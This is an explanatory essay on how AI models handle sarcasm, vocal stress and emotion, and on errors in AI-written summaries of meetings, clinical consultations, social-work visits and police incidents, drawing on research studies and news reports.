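Even a perfect reasoner would misread some remarks. If the reader knows nothing about Sam, the best guess is "sincere", and it will be wrong one time in four. The highest accuracy anyone can reach on a set of remarks is the average probability of each remark's most likely meaning. If a fifth of the remarks in a test were as unclear as Sam's and the rest were certain, the limit would be 95%. This limit applies however skilled the reader is, but more context can raise it.

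This may partly explain why sarcasm scores have improved so slowly. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, Inoshita and Mizuno (2025) tested several systems on three collections of forum posts and tweets. BERT, a 2018 model they trained for the task, averaged 72%. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 73% without special training, and their own method, which splits the judgment among several copies of that model, averaged 75%. Many of the items are single sentences without context, so the method uses one copy to generate a plausible situation for each. Larger models might do better, but neither models nor people can recover context that is missing from the data.

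Test makers often raise the highest achievable score by removing unclear items. Arai and Ren kept only the items on which at least four of five people agreed, about 81% of the total. Sam's remark might not have been included in their test, but an AI summarizer in a real meeting would still have to handle it.

The score also depends on who decides the right answer. In most sarcasm tests, observers label remarks that other people made. Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy argued in *iSarcasm* (2020) that these labels show what an audience perceives as sarcasm, which may differ from what the writer intended. They collected tweets labeled by their own writers and found that existing detectors did much worse on these than on earlier datasets.

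*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which contains about 7,000 replies to imagined situations. The person who wrote each reply rated how sarcastic it was from 1 to 6, and four to six observers rated it on the same scale. Observers can disagree about even a simple reply. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Two observers rated the answer 1, one rated it 2 and one rated it 3.

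Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition to predict the whole spread of observers' ratings instead of a single correct answer. The best system's predictions were off by about 0.75 points on average, against 1.17 for a baseline that always predicted the most common spread. A system this accurate can flag remarks that people would probably disagree about. But even a perfect prediction of the ratings would not reveal what the speaker meant, so it could not confirm a claim in a meeting record such as "Sam was being sarcastic."

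People also overestimate how clearly they express themselves in writing. Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues tested this in *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005). Students sent a partner short statements, some sarcastic and some serious, either by email or as voice recordings, and predicted how often the partner would tell which was which. They expected about 78% accuracy either way. Partners were right about three quarters of the time with the recordings, but only 56% of the time with the emails. Guessing would have given 50%.

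Kruger and colleagues' explanation is that senders hear the intended tone in their own heads and find it hard to imagine the message without it. If Sam later insists that the sarcasm was obvious, it may have been obvious in the meeting but not in the transcript. The statements in the experiment came with little context, so colleagues who know each other's circumstances may do better. But a summarizer that misses the sarcasm in a bare line of text may do no worse than a person would.

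## How well can AI use tone of voice?

In Kruger and colleagues' email experiments, people recognized sarcasm far more often when they heard the sender than when they read the same words. A transcript also loses stress. Suppose Lee says, "I can't review the specs by Friday." Stress on "I" suggests that a colleague might be able to do it, while stress on "Friday" suggests that Monday might be fine. A manager who reads only the transcript can't tell whether to find another reviewer or move the deadline. Models that take audio directly could avoid these losses if they use the tone and stress in the recording.

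### The same sentence with different stress

For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had an actor record 101 English sentences, each with at least two stress patterns that gave it different meanings. Models and human listeners then chose between two possible meanings for each recording, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Who answered | What they had | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual listeners | Recording | 92.6% |
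| GPT-4o | Correct transcript with the stressed words marked | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o | Transcript and stress marks from an automatic detector | 83.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recording | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o-audio | Recording | 68.8% |

Five open models scored between 49.5% and 56.8% from the recordings, so they were doing little better than guessing.

Gemini's main difficulty was finding the stressed words. When asked to list them, it found 75%, but only 36% of the words it listed were stressed. When given the correct transcript and stress marks along with the recording, it chose the right meaning 98.1% of the time, more often than individual listeners did.

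A transcript with stress marked can therefore be more useful to a summarizer than the raw recording. Software can add the marks. GPT-4o lost less than three points when they came from WhiStress, a stress detector built by the same research group. Marks would help human readers too, as in "I can't review the specs by FRIDAY", and BBC subtitlers already put stressed words in capitals. Training can also improve audio models. A small one that Yosha and colleagues trained on synthetic speech reached 86.2% from the recordings alone.

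The test probably overstates how much a summarizer loses by working from text. Its 218 recordings come from one actor, and annotators picked sentences whose meaning depends on stress. In a real conversation, the surrounding talk often shows which word the speaker would stress. If the manager had just offered to find another reviewer, a summarizer could guess from the text that Lee's problem was the date. *Knowing What to Stress* (2026), a benchmark for synthetic speech, gave text-only models a sentence and the conversation around it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the intended word 88% of the time.

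### Voice systems that act on the words

Identifying a speaker's tone is only useful if it affects what the system does next. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested this in June 2026 with four commercial conversational voice systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. Each system played an agent on phone calls in which the caller's tone contradicted their words. In the third call, for example, the system played a food drive recruiter, and the caller said in a mocking voice, "Wow, what a fantastic opportunity", followed by "Sign me up."

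The researchers ran each version of a call five times per system, so each cell in this table covers 20 runs. For the last column, they also told the systems to listen to the caller's voice and not to act on the words alone if the voice contradicted them.

| The call | Usual instructions | With the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|
| After a dropped emergency call, a crying caller insists that everything is fine | Ended the call in 20 runs | Ended the call in 19 runs |
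| A frightened customer authorizes a transfer of $8,400 | Approved it in 19 runs | Referred it to staff in 15 runs |
| A sarcastic caller agrees to volunteer | Enrolled the caller in 20 runs | Declined to enroll the caller in 1 run |

All four systems enrolled the sarcastic caller every time, even though the usual instructions for that call told them to consider whether the caller's agreement matched "their actual willingness". Three of the four could identify the sarcasm. When the researchers played them the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded sarcastic, they said yes far more often for the mocking version than for the sincere one. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, called the sincere version sarcastic in all 20 attempts and the mocking version sarcastic in only 4.

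A milder instruction to pay close attention to how the caller sounded had less effect. GPT Realtime 2 referred the frightened customer to staff in three of five runs, but it did the same with a calm customer. The instruction made it more suspicious but no better at telling the two customers apart. On the emergency call, both instructions led the systems to mention the caller's distress more often, but the systems still nearly always hung up.

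Bartelds and colleagues point out that an evaluator who reads only transcripts would miss these failures, because on paper the calls look normal.

The callers' voices were synthetic, and every call of a given type opened with the same clip, so five runs show how consistently a system handled one performance but give little evidence of how it would handle other voices. All five human listeners recognized the intended tone in the three emotional clips, but they also reported it in 4 of 15 judgments of the neutral ones. Real sarcasm is often subtler than a synthetic voice told to speak "sarcastically", so these clips may have been easier to recognize than Dana's tone would be.

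### Sarcasm that isn't there

When models are asked to look for sarcasm, audio can cause the opposite error. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's open models on clips from English sitcoms and Mandarin stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. The models judged each clip from the transcript alone, and again with the recording added.

For Qwen3-Omni in English, adding the recording raised false positives (sincere remarks labeled sarcastic) by 9.8 percentage points as a share of all clips. Only half the clips were sincere, so the model mislabeled about another one in five sincere remarks. Missed sarcasm fell by 7.5 points, so the model made slightly more mistakes in total with the audio. Its F1 score still rose by 2.7 points, because F1 doesn't count sincere remarks that are labeled correctly. A developer who looked only at F1 would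 conclude that the audio had helped. The audio would do more harm in a meeting, because nearly everything people say there is sincere.

Chen and colleagues then found that the misjudged remarks had higher pitch and more or less regular pauses, compared with sincere remarks that the models got right. The models seemed to treat an expressive voice combined with plain words as sarcasm. In one case, Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning cited a "high-pitched, drawn-out tone" that contradicted the words.

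The actual sarcasm in these recordings sounded different:

| | What marked real sarcasm | What misled the models |
|---|---|---|
| English sitcoms | Louder, lower-pitched and longer remarks | Higher pitch, more pauses |
| Mandarin comedy | Longer remarks, more pausing overall, more rises and falls in pitch | Higher average pitch, uneven pauses |

In English, the models' rule gets the direction of the pitch wrong. For example, if relieved about the delay, Sam might say "Well, that's great news" in a high, excited voice, and the model would misclassify the excitement as mockery.

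To test whether pitch and pauses caused the errors, the researchers raised the pitch by about 9% and stretched the pauses in sincere clips that the models had judged correctly. They changed nothing else and stayed within the range of natural speech in the collection. In English, the models then called 34% to 61% of these clips sarcastic. The highest figure came from Qwen3-Omni when it had the transcript and a muffled recording that kept the melody of the voice but not the words. Lowering the pitch and evening out the pauses in misjudged clips corrected 30% to 56% of the errors.

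Gemini 3 Flash made the same kind of mistake less often. Edits designed for Alibaba's models changed Gemini's answer on up to 17% of clips.

Sarcasm may have no reliable tone for a model to learn. Chen and colleagues note that some studies of English found lower pitch in sarcasm and others higher, and that the most consistent sign is longer duration. Television performers may also exaggerate the tone. *ProSarc* (Singh, Sood and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses only the voice. Its F1 score was 75.3% on sitcom speech but 62.9% on spontaneous podcast speech.

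### From hearing a tone to using it

The commercial systems ignored sarcasm that they could identify, while Qwen3-Omni labeled sincere remarks as sarcastic. The tasks explain part of this difference. Chen and colleagues asked whether the speaker was sarcastic, which made anything unusual in the voice look like evidence of sarcasm. The system recruiting volunteers could complete its task using only the words "Sign me up."

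Audio models convert a recording into long lists of numbers, which they transform through many layers before producing an answer. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) examined these numbers in four open models to see whether they differed with tone, for example between the question "You're finished?" and the statement "You're finished." They then measured how much the models used tone in their answers by comparing each model's scores when it was given only a transcript, the audio, or a transcript that described the tone in writing.

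share of the cue used = (score with audio − score with transcript) / (score with written cue − score with transcript)

If a model recognizes 40% of questions from the transcript alone, 55% from the audio and 90% when the transcript states the tone, then the audio has added 15 of a possible 50 points, or 30%. On this measure, three of the four models scored between 30% and 36% in the actual test of questions and statements. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, scored zero. Its internal numbers separated the questions from the statements perfectly, yet it answered "statement" every time unless the text indicated a question.

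Peng and Nuchged tested 11 combinations of model and speech collection. In seven, the model represented the tone correctly but used only part of that information. In one of the other four, Audio Flamingo 3 used 92% of the emotional information in a collection of acted speech. In two more, Phi-4 lost most of the emotional information before it reached the part of the model that produces language. In the last, Qwen2.5-Omni represented emotion only weakly.

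To make Qwen2.5-Omni rely more on the tone it had represented, Peng and Nuchged pushed its internal numbers toward "angry". The share of angry clips it recognized rose from 37% to 100%, but stronger pushes of this kind also made it misclassify some clips from the opposite category. The change biased the model toward one answer instead of helping it tell the clips apart, much as the milder instruction made GPT Realtime 2 treat calm customers as suspect too.

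Tone can also shift a model's judgment without making it more accurate. *CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the words in sarcastic and sincere clips unintelligible, then compared versions with and without the speaker's natural pitch and loudness. Qwen3-Omni gave the version with natural delivery a higher sarcasm score in 75% of Mandarin clips and 83% of English ones. But the increase was almost as large for sincere remarks as for sarcastic ones, and the model still answered "not sarcastic" every time. The model distinguished sarcastic from sincere clips much better when the words were kept and the delivery was flattened, so it was relying mostly on the words.

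Some models also fail at an earlier step, detecting how the sound changes. *VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a feature such as pitch, loudness or speed rose or fell during a short clip. People averaged 94.4% accuracy, and all of them judged loudness correctly. The best model averaged 51.8%, while guessing would give 50%. The models retained information about loudness internally but didn't use it in their answers, and information about some other changes faded from layer to layer.

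These studies suggest that current models can roughly detect when a voice is expressive but are much worse at identifying what the expression means. They rely on the words unless the task calls for a judgment about tone, in which case they may treat any expressive voice as significant. Telling a summarizer to pay more attention to tone could therefore make it miss less sarcasm but report sarcasm that wasn't there.

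### Systems that do act on what they hear

Some newer systems do better. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 audio systems in September 2026 on 183 scenarios from fields such as banking, healthcare and emergency calls. In each scenario, the words stay the same, but a change in the sound changes the correct action. Mangla compared each system's choices when it heard the call with its choices when it read the transcript, and did the same for a control pipeline that works only from text. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 responded to the audio more than the control did.

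The four leading systems, from Google, Alibaba and Xiaomi, usually acted on alarm in a caller's voice. When they recognized panic, gasping or grief in a call that needed a protective response, they went ahead with the caller's literal request only 6% of the time. When they recognized quieter states, including confusion, resignation and sarcasm, they did so 52% of the time. None of the four simply opened a claim when a panicked caller reported "water everywhere" to an insurer. All four recognized the sarcasm when a shopper answered "Oh absolutely, add that on" to a warranty offer, but they still started the sign-up.

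Sarcasm was the hardest cue in the benchmark. On average, only 4 of the 28 systems acted correctly on each sarcastic scenario, though there were just eight of these scenarios. Newer releases weren't always better. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to the audio slightly less than Gemini 3.7 Flash did.

The leading systems mostly recognized the tone but failed to act on it. Mangla estimates that hearing perfectly would raise their scores by 4 points, while deciding perfectly what to do would raise them by 28. Two additions to the prompt helped: a rule about what to do if the caller sounded a certain way, and a written description of the voice. On emotional calls that originally came without a rule, the two together raised Gemini 3.7 Flash from 40% correct to 83%. Across all calls with an audible cue, a text-only model given the written description was right 76% of the time, while no unaided audio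 system exceeded 57%.

This matches *StressTest*, in which GPT-4o did better with written stress marks than GPT-4o-audio did with the recording. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, found the same pattern in tests of safety, fairness and privacy. For example, when someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away, the words are harmless but the slurring is a reason for caution. Leading models could usually identify such cues when asked, and they responded properly when the transcript stated them, but they often failed to act on cues that were only in the audio. This happened even though the researchers had reminded the models that the right response might depend on the voice.

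A meeting tool could use this finding in two steps. The first would detect marked changes in delivery and note them in the transcript, and the second would summarize the transcript, with instructions for using those notes. Dana's line might become "Oh, sure. Who needs testing? [flat voice, long pause before answering]".

But the written descriptions in Mangla's test were unrealistically good, because they came from the instructions used to produce the synthetic voices. When Gemini 3.7 Flash had to write its own description of the voice before acting, its score rose by only about 3 points, too little to rule out chance. Its descriptions were often too mild, such as "stressed and weary" for a caller who was sobbing. Nearly all the clips also used the same synthetic voice, and Mangla drew the line between alarm and quiet states after seeing the data. The sarcasm result fits the tests by Bartelds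 and colleagues, but 6% and 52% are not reliable estimates of the rates in real calls.

### Crying and distress

Emotion is also a problem, because even a system that detects every sound perfectly can't detect what the speaker feels. Sarcastic speakers usually want at least some listeners to understand them, but people often have feelings that they don't intend to communicate or that they try to hide.

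The best-known review of the evidence on emotional expression, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, covers faces. It concludes that people express the same emotion in different ways depending on the person, the culture and the situation, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. The same is true of voices. A shaking voice may come from fear, anger, cold or a medical condition, and some people become very quiet when they are furious.

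The information models pick up from a voice may be cruder than the labels they give it. Peng and Nuchged looked for the internal features that most influenced models' answers about emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, the strongest ones tracked the energy in the voice. Energy helps distinguish an agitated speaker from a calm one, but it is much less useful for telling anger from excitement, since people may shout for either reason.

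High scores on emotion tests can also mislead. In a collection such as CREMA-D, which Peng and Nuchged used, actors perform a named emotion, and the label records that emotion. If a model labels these performances correctly, that is some evidence that it would recognize an openly angry colleague, but little evidence that it would recognize an angry colleague who is trying to stay polite.

Some products that report a speaker's "sentiment" don't use the voice. Mangla found that the documentation of two speech recognition companies, AssemblyAI and Deepgram, describes this feature as an analysis of the transcript. If Sam said "great news" bitterly, such a feature could easily mark it as positive.

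A record can avoid some of these problems by describing behavior instead of naming a state. Others can hear and check that a person is crying, but "distressed" describes what the person feels. People also cry from relief or laughter, and a distressed person may not cry. It is easy to go from describing the behavior to naming the feeling. For the emergency call in the test by Bartelds and colleagues, the researchers had the synthetic caller cry, then asked the systems whether the speaker sounded distressed. Distress was a reasonable inference about someone crying on an emergency call, but it depended on the situation as well as the sound.

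Suppose Sam's voice shakes during the meeting. A summarizer could report this in several ways, each claiming more than the last.

| Entry | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Sam's voice shook. | How Sam sounded |
| Sam sounded upset. | How a listener would interpret the sound |
| Sam was upset. | What Sam felt |
| Sam was upset about the delay. | What Sam felt and why |

The last two entries are interpretive claims that only Sam could confirm, while a colleague with the recording could confirm the first entry and argue with the second. The law may also treat the last two differently, since the European Union largely bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices.

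Describing a speaker's behavior often gives readers enough to act on. "The caller said everything was fine while crying" gives an emergency supervisor a good reason to send someone. "The caller was distressed" is vaguer and leaves out the contradiction that made the call worrying. Gemini's "stressed and weary" likewise guesses at a state and omits the sobbing. Court reporters' "(Weeping)" and captioners' "[voice breaking]" describe behavior.

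A description of behavior can still be wrong or unfair. "Shouted" and "raised her voice" may describe the same moment but leave different impressions of the speaker. Software can also add convincing details that aren't in the recording. When Bartelds and colleagues asked GPT Realtime 2 to identify accents, it often named the country the speaker was talking about and cited pronunciation features that the voice didn't have. A note such as "[voice shaking]" therefore needs a link to that moment in the recording so readers can listen.

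If the summary doesn't mention Sam's voice, readers can conclude little about how he felt. He may have been calm, he may have been upset without sounding it, or the software may have missed something.

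## What do AI summaries get wrong about what people meant?

Tests of sarcasm or tone pick out one remark for a model to interpret, but a summarizer has to notice on its own that Dana's "Oh, sure. Who needs testing?" needs interpreting. It also has to decide whether the remark belongs in the notes and write a sentence that readers will take as an account of what happened. Researchers have therefore also checked finished summaries against the conversations and found mistakes that a multiple-choice test can't reveal.

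### Plausible guesses written as facts

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) tested how GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, summarize short everyday dialogues. Some were chats invented by linguists, and others were spoken conversations. Two linguists marked every passage in the summaries that conflicted with the dialogue or lacked support in it. They found such passages in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries. An earlier study found such passages in under 5% of news summaries by GPT-3, an older model, so conversation seems much harder to summarize than news.

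In one dialogue, Peyton says, "I have been asking you to bring that video game for me", and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." According to the summary, Cameron could not bring a video game for "their daughter Peyton", but nobody in the dialogue mentions a daughter. It is a fair guess, but Peyton could also be Cameron's partner, since people call their partners "honey" and many adults play video games.

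Ferracane and colleagues call this a circumstantial inference, meaning a statement that the conversation makes plausible but doesn't directly support. About 38% of the two language models' errors were of this kind. For BART, an older, smaller model specially trained to summarize, the figure was 1%.

More than half of the errors by BART and similar models were failures of logic, such as a lost "not" or a wrong verb. The language models made far fewer of these, so BART was not the more careful model overall. But readers may check the transcript when a sentence is garbled, whereas they would see no reason to check "their daughter Peyton."

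Ferracane and colleagues explain the error with Grice's maxim about giving as much information as the purpose needs. People leave out what they both know, so Cameron has no reason to tell Peyton how they are related. A summarizer writing for outsiders deduces the relationship and states it. This differs from working out what Lee meant by "I'm away from Wednesday", because Lee wanted the manager to draw a conclusion, while neither Cameron nor Peyton was trying to convey how they are related.

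Ferracane and colleagues think such inferences may be reasonable, and sometimes useful, in casual conversation. They are more worried about medicine, where a summarizer might infer that a patient has diabetes because the doctor discussed blood sugar. The doctor might have been checking it because the patient was prescribed steroids, but the next doctor would read in the file that the patient has diabetes.

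The danger of an inference depends more on what somebody will do with the sentence than on the setting. "Their daughter" in the summary of a family chat would matter a great deal if the summary reached a custody hearing, while many inferences in a clinic are harmless.

The language models also credited statements to the wrong source. These misattributions made up 58% of the cases in which they confused people, whereas BART's errors of this kind were nearly always wrong pronouns or names. In the invented meeting, a misattribution would be a note that Sam, who may have promised a customer the launch date, had objected to shipping on Friday.

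These figures depend partly on judgment. The two linguists' markings matched only about two thirds of the time, and one of the researchers then sorted the errors into classes. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the rates are little evidence of how the best models of late 2026 perform. The classes are still useful because later studies have found similar errors.

### A joke reported as an opinion

Ferracane and colleagues treat it as a separate class of error when a summary reports metaphors, jokes or sarcasm literally. In their example, Alyssa asks Derek whether he has seen the singer Fergie perform the national anthem. Derek replies, "This is not normal." Alyssa says, "The best part is that she acts like she nailed it." The summary reads, "Alyssa likes Fergie's national anthem."

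Alyssa was making fun of the performance, but the summarizer apparently took "the best part" as praise. This is the same mistake as writing that Dana agreed to ship without testing. The dialogue had enough evidence to prevent it, since people don't say that someone "acts like" she nailed something if they think she did. The summary leaves out that remark, so its readers can't spot the mistake.

### Leaving out "the customer said"

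Some summaries mislead because they leave out who made a claim. Suppose a customer tells a bank, "I never authorized that payment," and the notes of the call read, "The customer did not authorize the payment." The summarizer understood what the customer meant, but the bank's record now states the customer's claim as fact, even though nobody has investigated it.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "viewpoint distortion" and reports it in 20.8% of 192 summaries. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to summarize written chats between people and an AI assistant faithfully and concisely. Annotators then checked each summary for ten types of error.

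In one example, a person tells the assistant that some television series have too many episodes to get through. The summary reads, "The human did not have enough time to watch these shows", which states this as fact instead of attributing it to the person. The error hardly matters here, and Ramnath and colleagues accept it in low-stakes conversations, but they consider it a problem in high-stakes ones, such as a call between a client and a bank.

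Two of their other classes concern meaning more directly:

- **Changed meaning** includes exaggerations, misunderstood idioms and questions rewritten as statements. If the manager asks, "Could we drop the second round of tests?", a note that the manager wants to drop it belongs here.
- **Extrinsic context** covers explanations that the summarizer adds, including reasons for what somebody said. In a made-up example, a person asks for a steak recipe and the summary adds "probably because they were hungry".

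Nothing in the chat supports that last addition, so it is a guess, even though the word "probably" makes it look careful. A note that Lee turned down the review "probably because of the workload" would have the same fault, since Lee mentioned only being away. Readers would also remember the reason, because a reason makes a refusal easier to understand.

Ramnath and colleagues counted at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries, and most of their classes of hallucination appeared in about 15% to 30%. Their count includes errors as small as writing "Brooklyn 90" for the series "Brooklyn 99", so it doesn't show that 70% of AI summaries mislead people about what a speaker meant.

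Summaries most often skipped turns from the middle of a chat, and most invented remarks and explanations came at the end. The summary in the television example closes with "The human then thanked the assistant", although the chat stops at the assistant's last suggestion. The summarizer may have added the thanks because chats often end that way. Meetings often end with agreement, so if the manager's last words are "So, Friday?" and nobody answers before the recording stops, a summarizer might make the same kind of error and write that the team agreed on Friday.

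These chats were in some ways easier to summarize than a meeting, because they had two participants, called "Human" and "Assistant", and no tone of voice. The annotators found no summary that assumed a speaker's gender or race, but Ramnath and colleagues had seen such assumptions in a collection of chats between named people.

### When "might" becomes "will"

Suppose Dana says, "We might be able to ship on the 14th if the tests pass." A summarizer can shorten this by dropping the condition ("Dana thought the team might ship on the 14th"), then the doubt ("Dana said the team would ship on the 14th"), and finally Dana ("The team will ship on the 14th"). Each cut is small, and the last version reads like a normal line in meeting minutes, but it records a promise that nobody made.

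Hedges are easy to lose because they look like padding. The summarizer in *Re-FRAME* deliberately filters out remarks such as "Maybe we should..." When language models summarize scientific papers, they often drop details that limit a finding, even when the prompt asks for accuracy. Researchers who study meeting summaries already classify such errors. Ramnath and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, TofuEval, that has a class for "tense/modality" errors, which would cover changing "might" to "will".

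In a meeting, a hedge often shows how far somebody is willing to commit. If Lee says, "I could try to look at the specs on the train", the manager would be wise to find a second reviewer. A list of action items has no obvious place for "could try", so the notes are likely to read "Lee to review the specs". If Lee doesn't review them, he looks unreliable the following week, even though he never agreed to do it.

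The instructions can also encourage a model to invent agreement. *OSynth* prompts summarizers for "decisions made", and many note templates have a heading for them. A model that has to put something under that heading may list a suggestion nobody opposed as a decision. Silence in a meeting sometimes means consent, but it can also mean that people are tired or waiting to complain to the manager in private. Neither Ferracane and colleagues nor Ramnath and colleagues count invented agreements separately, so their results don't show how common these are.

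A summary can also make speakers sound more positive or negative than they were, even if every fact in it is correct. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a project that looked for such shifts in six models' summaries of product reviews, news and 1,000 media interviews. People who read positive AI summaries of reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for people who read the original reviews. Shopping decisions differ from meetings, and any short positive text might have had some of this effect. Still, an executive who reads only the summary of a meeting where people voiced doubts could come away similarly confident.

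### Misheard, misunderstood or left out

Workplace reports often call all these faults "hallucinations" or "inaccuracies", although they come from different steps of the process. Suppose Lee says, "I can't review the specs by Friday."

| Fault | What the notes contain | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | Lee can review the specs by Friday. | The speech recognizer missed the end of "can't" |
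| Wrong inference | Lee refused to help with the launch. | The summarizer read too much into a correct transcript |
| Omission | Nothing about the specs | The summarizer left out the exchange |

Better speech recognition would fix only the first of these errors. A reader can usually find the second by looking up Lee's remark in the transcript, but when a summary leaves a remark out, the reader has nothing to look up.

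### Medical notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Twenty-seven of these products are in use, and none is regulated as a medical device.

A wrong drug name usually starts with a misheard word, but a language model can make the error worse, as when Gemini tried to correct a misspelled antifungal and changed it to an opioid. A wrong diagnosis can come from the speech recognizer, which might transcribe "hypotension" as "hypertension", or from the summarizer, which might infer diabetes from a remark about blood sugar. The doctor who signs the note needs to catch both kinds of error. They can spot an unfamiliar drug name at a glance, but a plausible diagnosis that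 nobody made will look like their own.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes. The clinicians found unsupported content in 1.47% of them. If such sentences were scattered at random, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The notes also omitted relevant content from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. By improving their prompts and procedures, however, Asgari and colleagues reduced major errors below the rates that earlier studies had reported for human note-takers. Doctors also forget and mishear things, and they often write their notes hours later.

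Counts like these start from a transcript, so they can't include anything missing from it. According to Health Tech World's *AI scribes used by doctors may miss vital body language cues* (2026), a review warned that scribes may miss clinically important nonverbal cues, such as body language. If a patient says "It's fine" but winces while standing up, the audio captures only the words. The doctor could say "I can see that hurts" for the recording, much as a lawyer describes a gesture for the court reporter.

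Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods study AI scribes from a medical humanities perspective. According to Durham University's summary, *ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, they think a scribe is more like "another clinician in the room" than a stenographer, because it exercises judgment, selects what to include, and brings in assumptions. They warn that notes that favor standard medical facts may leave out patients' emotions, doubts and own explanations of their illness.

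This can happen even if every sentence in the note is true. Suppose a patient says, "I keep thinking it's the new tablets, but I suppose that's silly." A note that reads "Patient reports fatigue for three weeks" leaves out a possible side effect and the patient's embarrassment at suggesting it. A scribe that wrote "Fatigue caused by new medication" would keep the explanation but leave out the doubt and the fact that it was the patient's idea. Busy doctors leave such things out too. Ostherr and her colleagues argue about what could go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does.

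### Social workers' records

Social workers in Britain have quickly adopted similar tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found them in use at 85 local authorities, according to CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 people in England and Scotland, mostly social workers who had used the tools. Social Work Today's *‘Biased outputs’ and ‘hallucinations’* (2026) reports that the researchers found widespread enthusiasm, along with growing concerns about accuracy and ethics.

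In the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's Oliver Bruff said that some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here or there. Several social workers said they were more present in conversations because they no longer had to type.

CARE mentions "gibberish" among the errors. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a far more serious one, in which an AI-generated summary falsely stated that a person had expressed suicidal ideation. Gibberish is obvious to a reader, but a court could rely on a false claim about someone's state of mind when deciding whether to take a child into care.

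Such an entry could come from any step of the process:

- The recognizer could invent a phrase during a silence. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that OpenAI's Whisper added made-up phrases or sentences to about 1% of the recordings they tested, and that it did so more often when a recording had long pauses.
- The summarizer could turn a social worker's routine question about suicidal thoughts into something the parent had said.
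- The parent could say, "I can't go on like this", about the housing situation, and the summarizer could take it as a threat of suicide.

All three errors would produce the same sentence in the file. The first is a misheard word in the broad sense, the second is a misattribution, and the third is a wrong inference about a feeling. A reader could tell which one occurred only by checking the recording.

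In Hilborne's article, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE argues that tools which fill gaps in poor audio have "integrated a hallucination risk as a design choice". She also says that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard, so the recording may be gone by the time a parent disputes what the tool wrote. A parent who says "I never said that" would then have no way to prove it. Lefley points out that a parent who did say it could also deny it, knowing that no recording exists.

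Some managers see these tools as recording speech rather than interpreting it. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that he thinks of his council's tool, Magic Notes, as a Dictaphone and a typist. He said that his staff don't ask it to analyze data, and that they must edit and take responsibility for every note.

Yet he also said that the tool records an hour of supervision and produces a list of actions. To do that, it has to decide which remarks were commitments, which a typist doesn't do. Before they had the tool, Morgan said, the supervisor and the social worker would stop to write down each action they agreed on, which could take up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. They were understandably glad to stop doing this, but the pauses also gave them both a chance to notice if they hadn't actually agreed. The automatic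 list arrives after that chance has passed.

AI summaries can omit or soften details depending on a person's gender. Lepone (2025) reports on a study of care-record summaries, led by Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics, in which models summarized the same case notes with only the person's gender changed. Gemma, an open model from Google, mentioned physical and mental health significantly more in the summaries about men. It made women's health problems sound less severe and sometimes left out specific needs. The models worked from written notes, so mishearing can't explain the difference. A social worker checking a single record couldn't see the pattern, because each summary might look reasonable on its own. Someone would have to compare many pairs of summaries to find it.

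The interviews can't show how often a tool invents or omits something, because nobody compared a sample of notes with the recordings. They do show that serious errors reach people who are supposed to check for them. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the tools could free up considerable time, but could have serious consequences if nobody reviews their outputs properly.

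### Police reports

Police officers in several US states file reports drafted by software from body-camera audio. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested such software, one draft described an officer turning into a frog. The Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background.

The software treated fictional speech from the film as part of the incident, though it had probably picked up the words correctly. Someone in the room knows the television is on and ignores it without thinking, but someone with only the audio has to work out which voices belong to the incident and whether the speakers mean what they say.

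Nobody would have filed a report about a frog, but dialogue from a crime drama would be more dangerous because a line like "Put the knife down" fits in a police report. So would a witness's imitation of somebody else's threat. If a woman tells an officer, "And he goes, 'I'll kill you'", the AI could miss that she is quoting him and attribute the threat to her.

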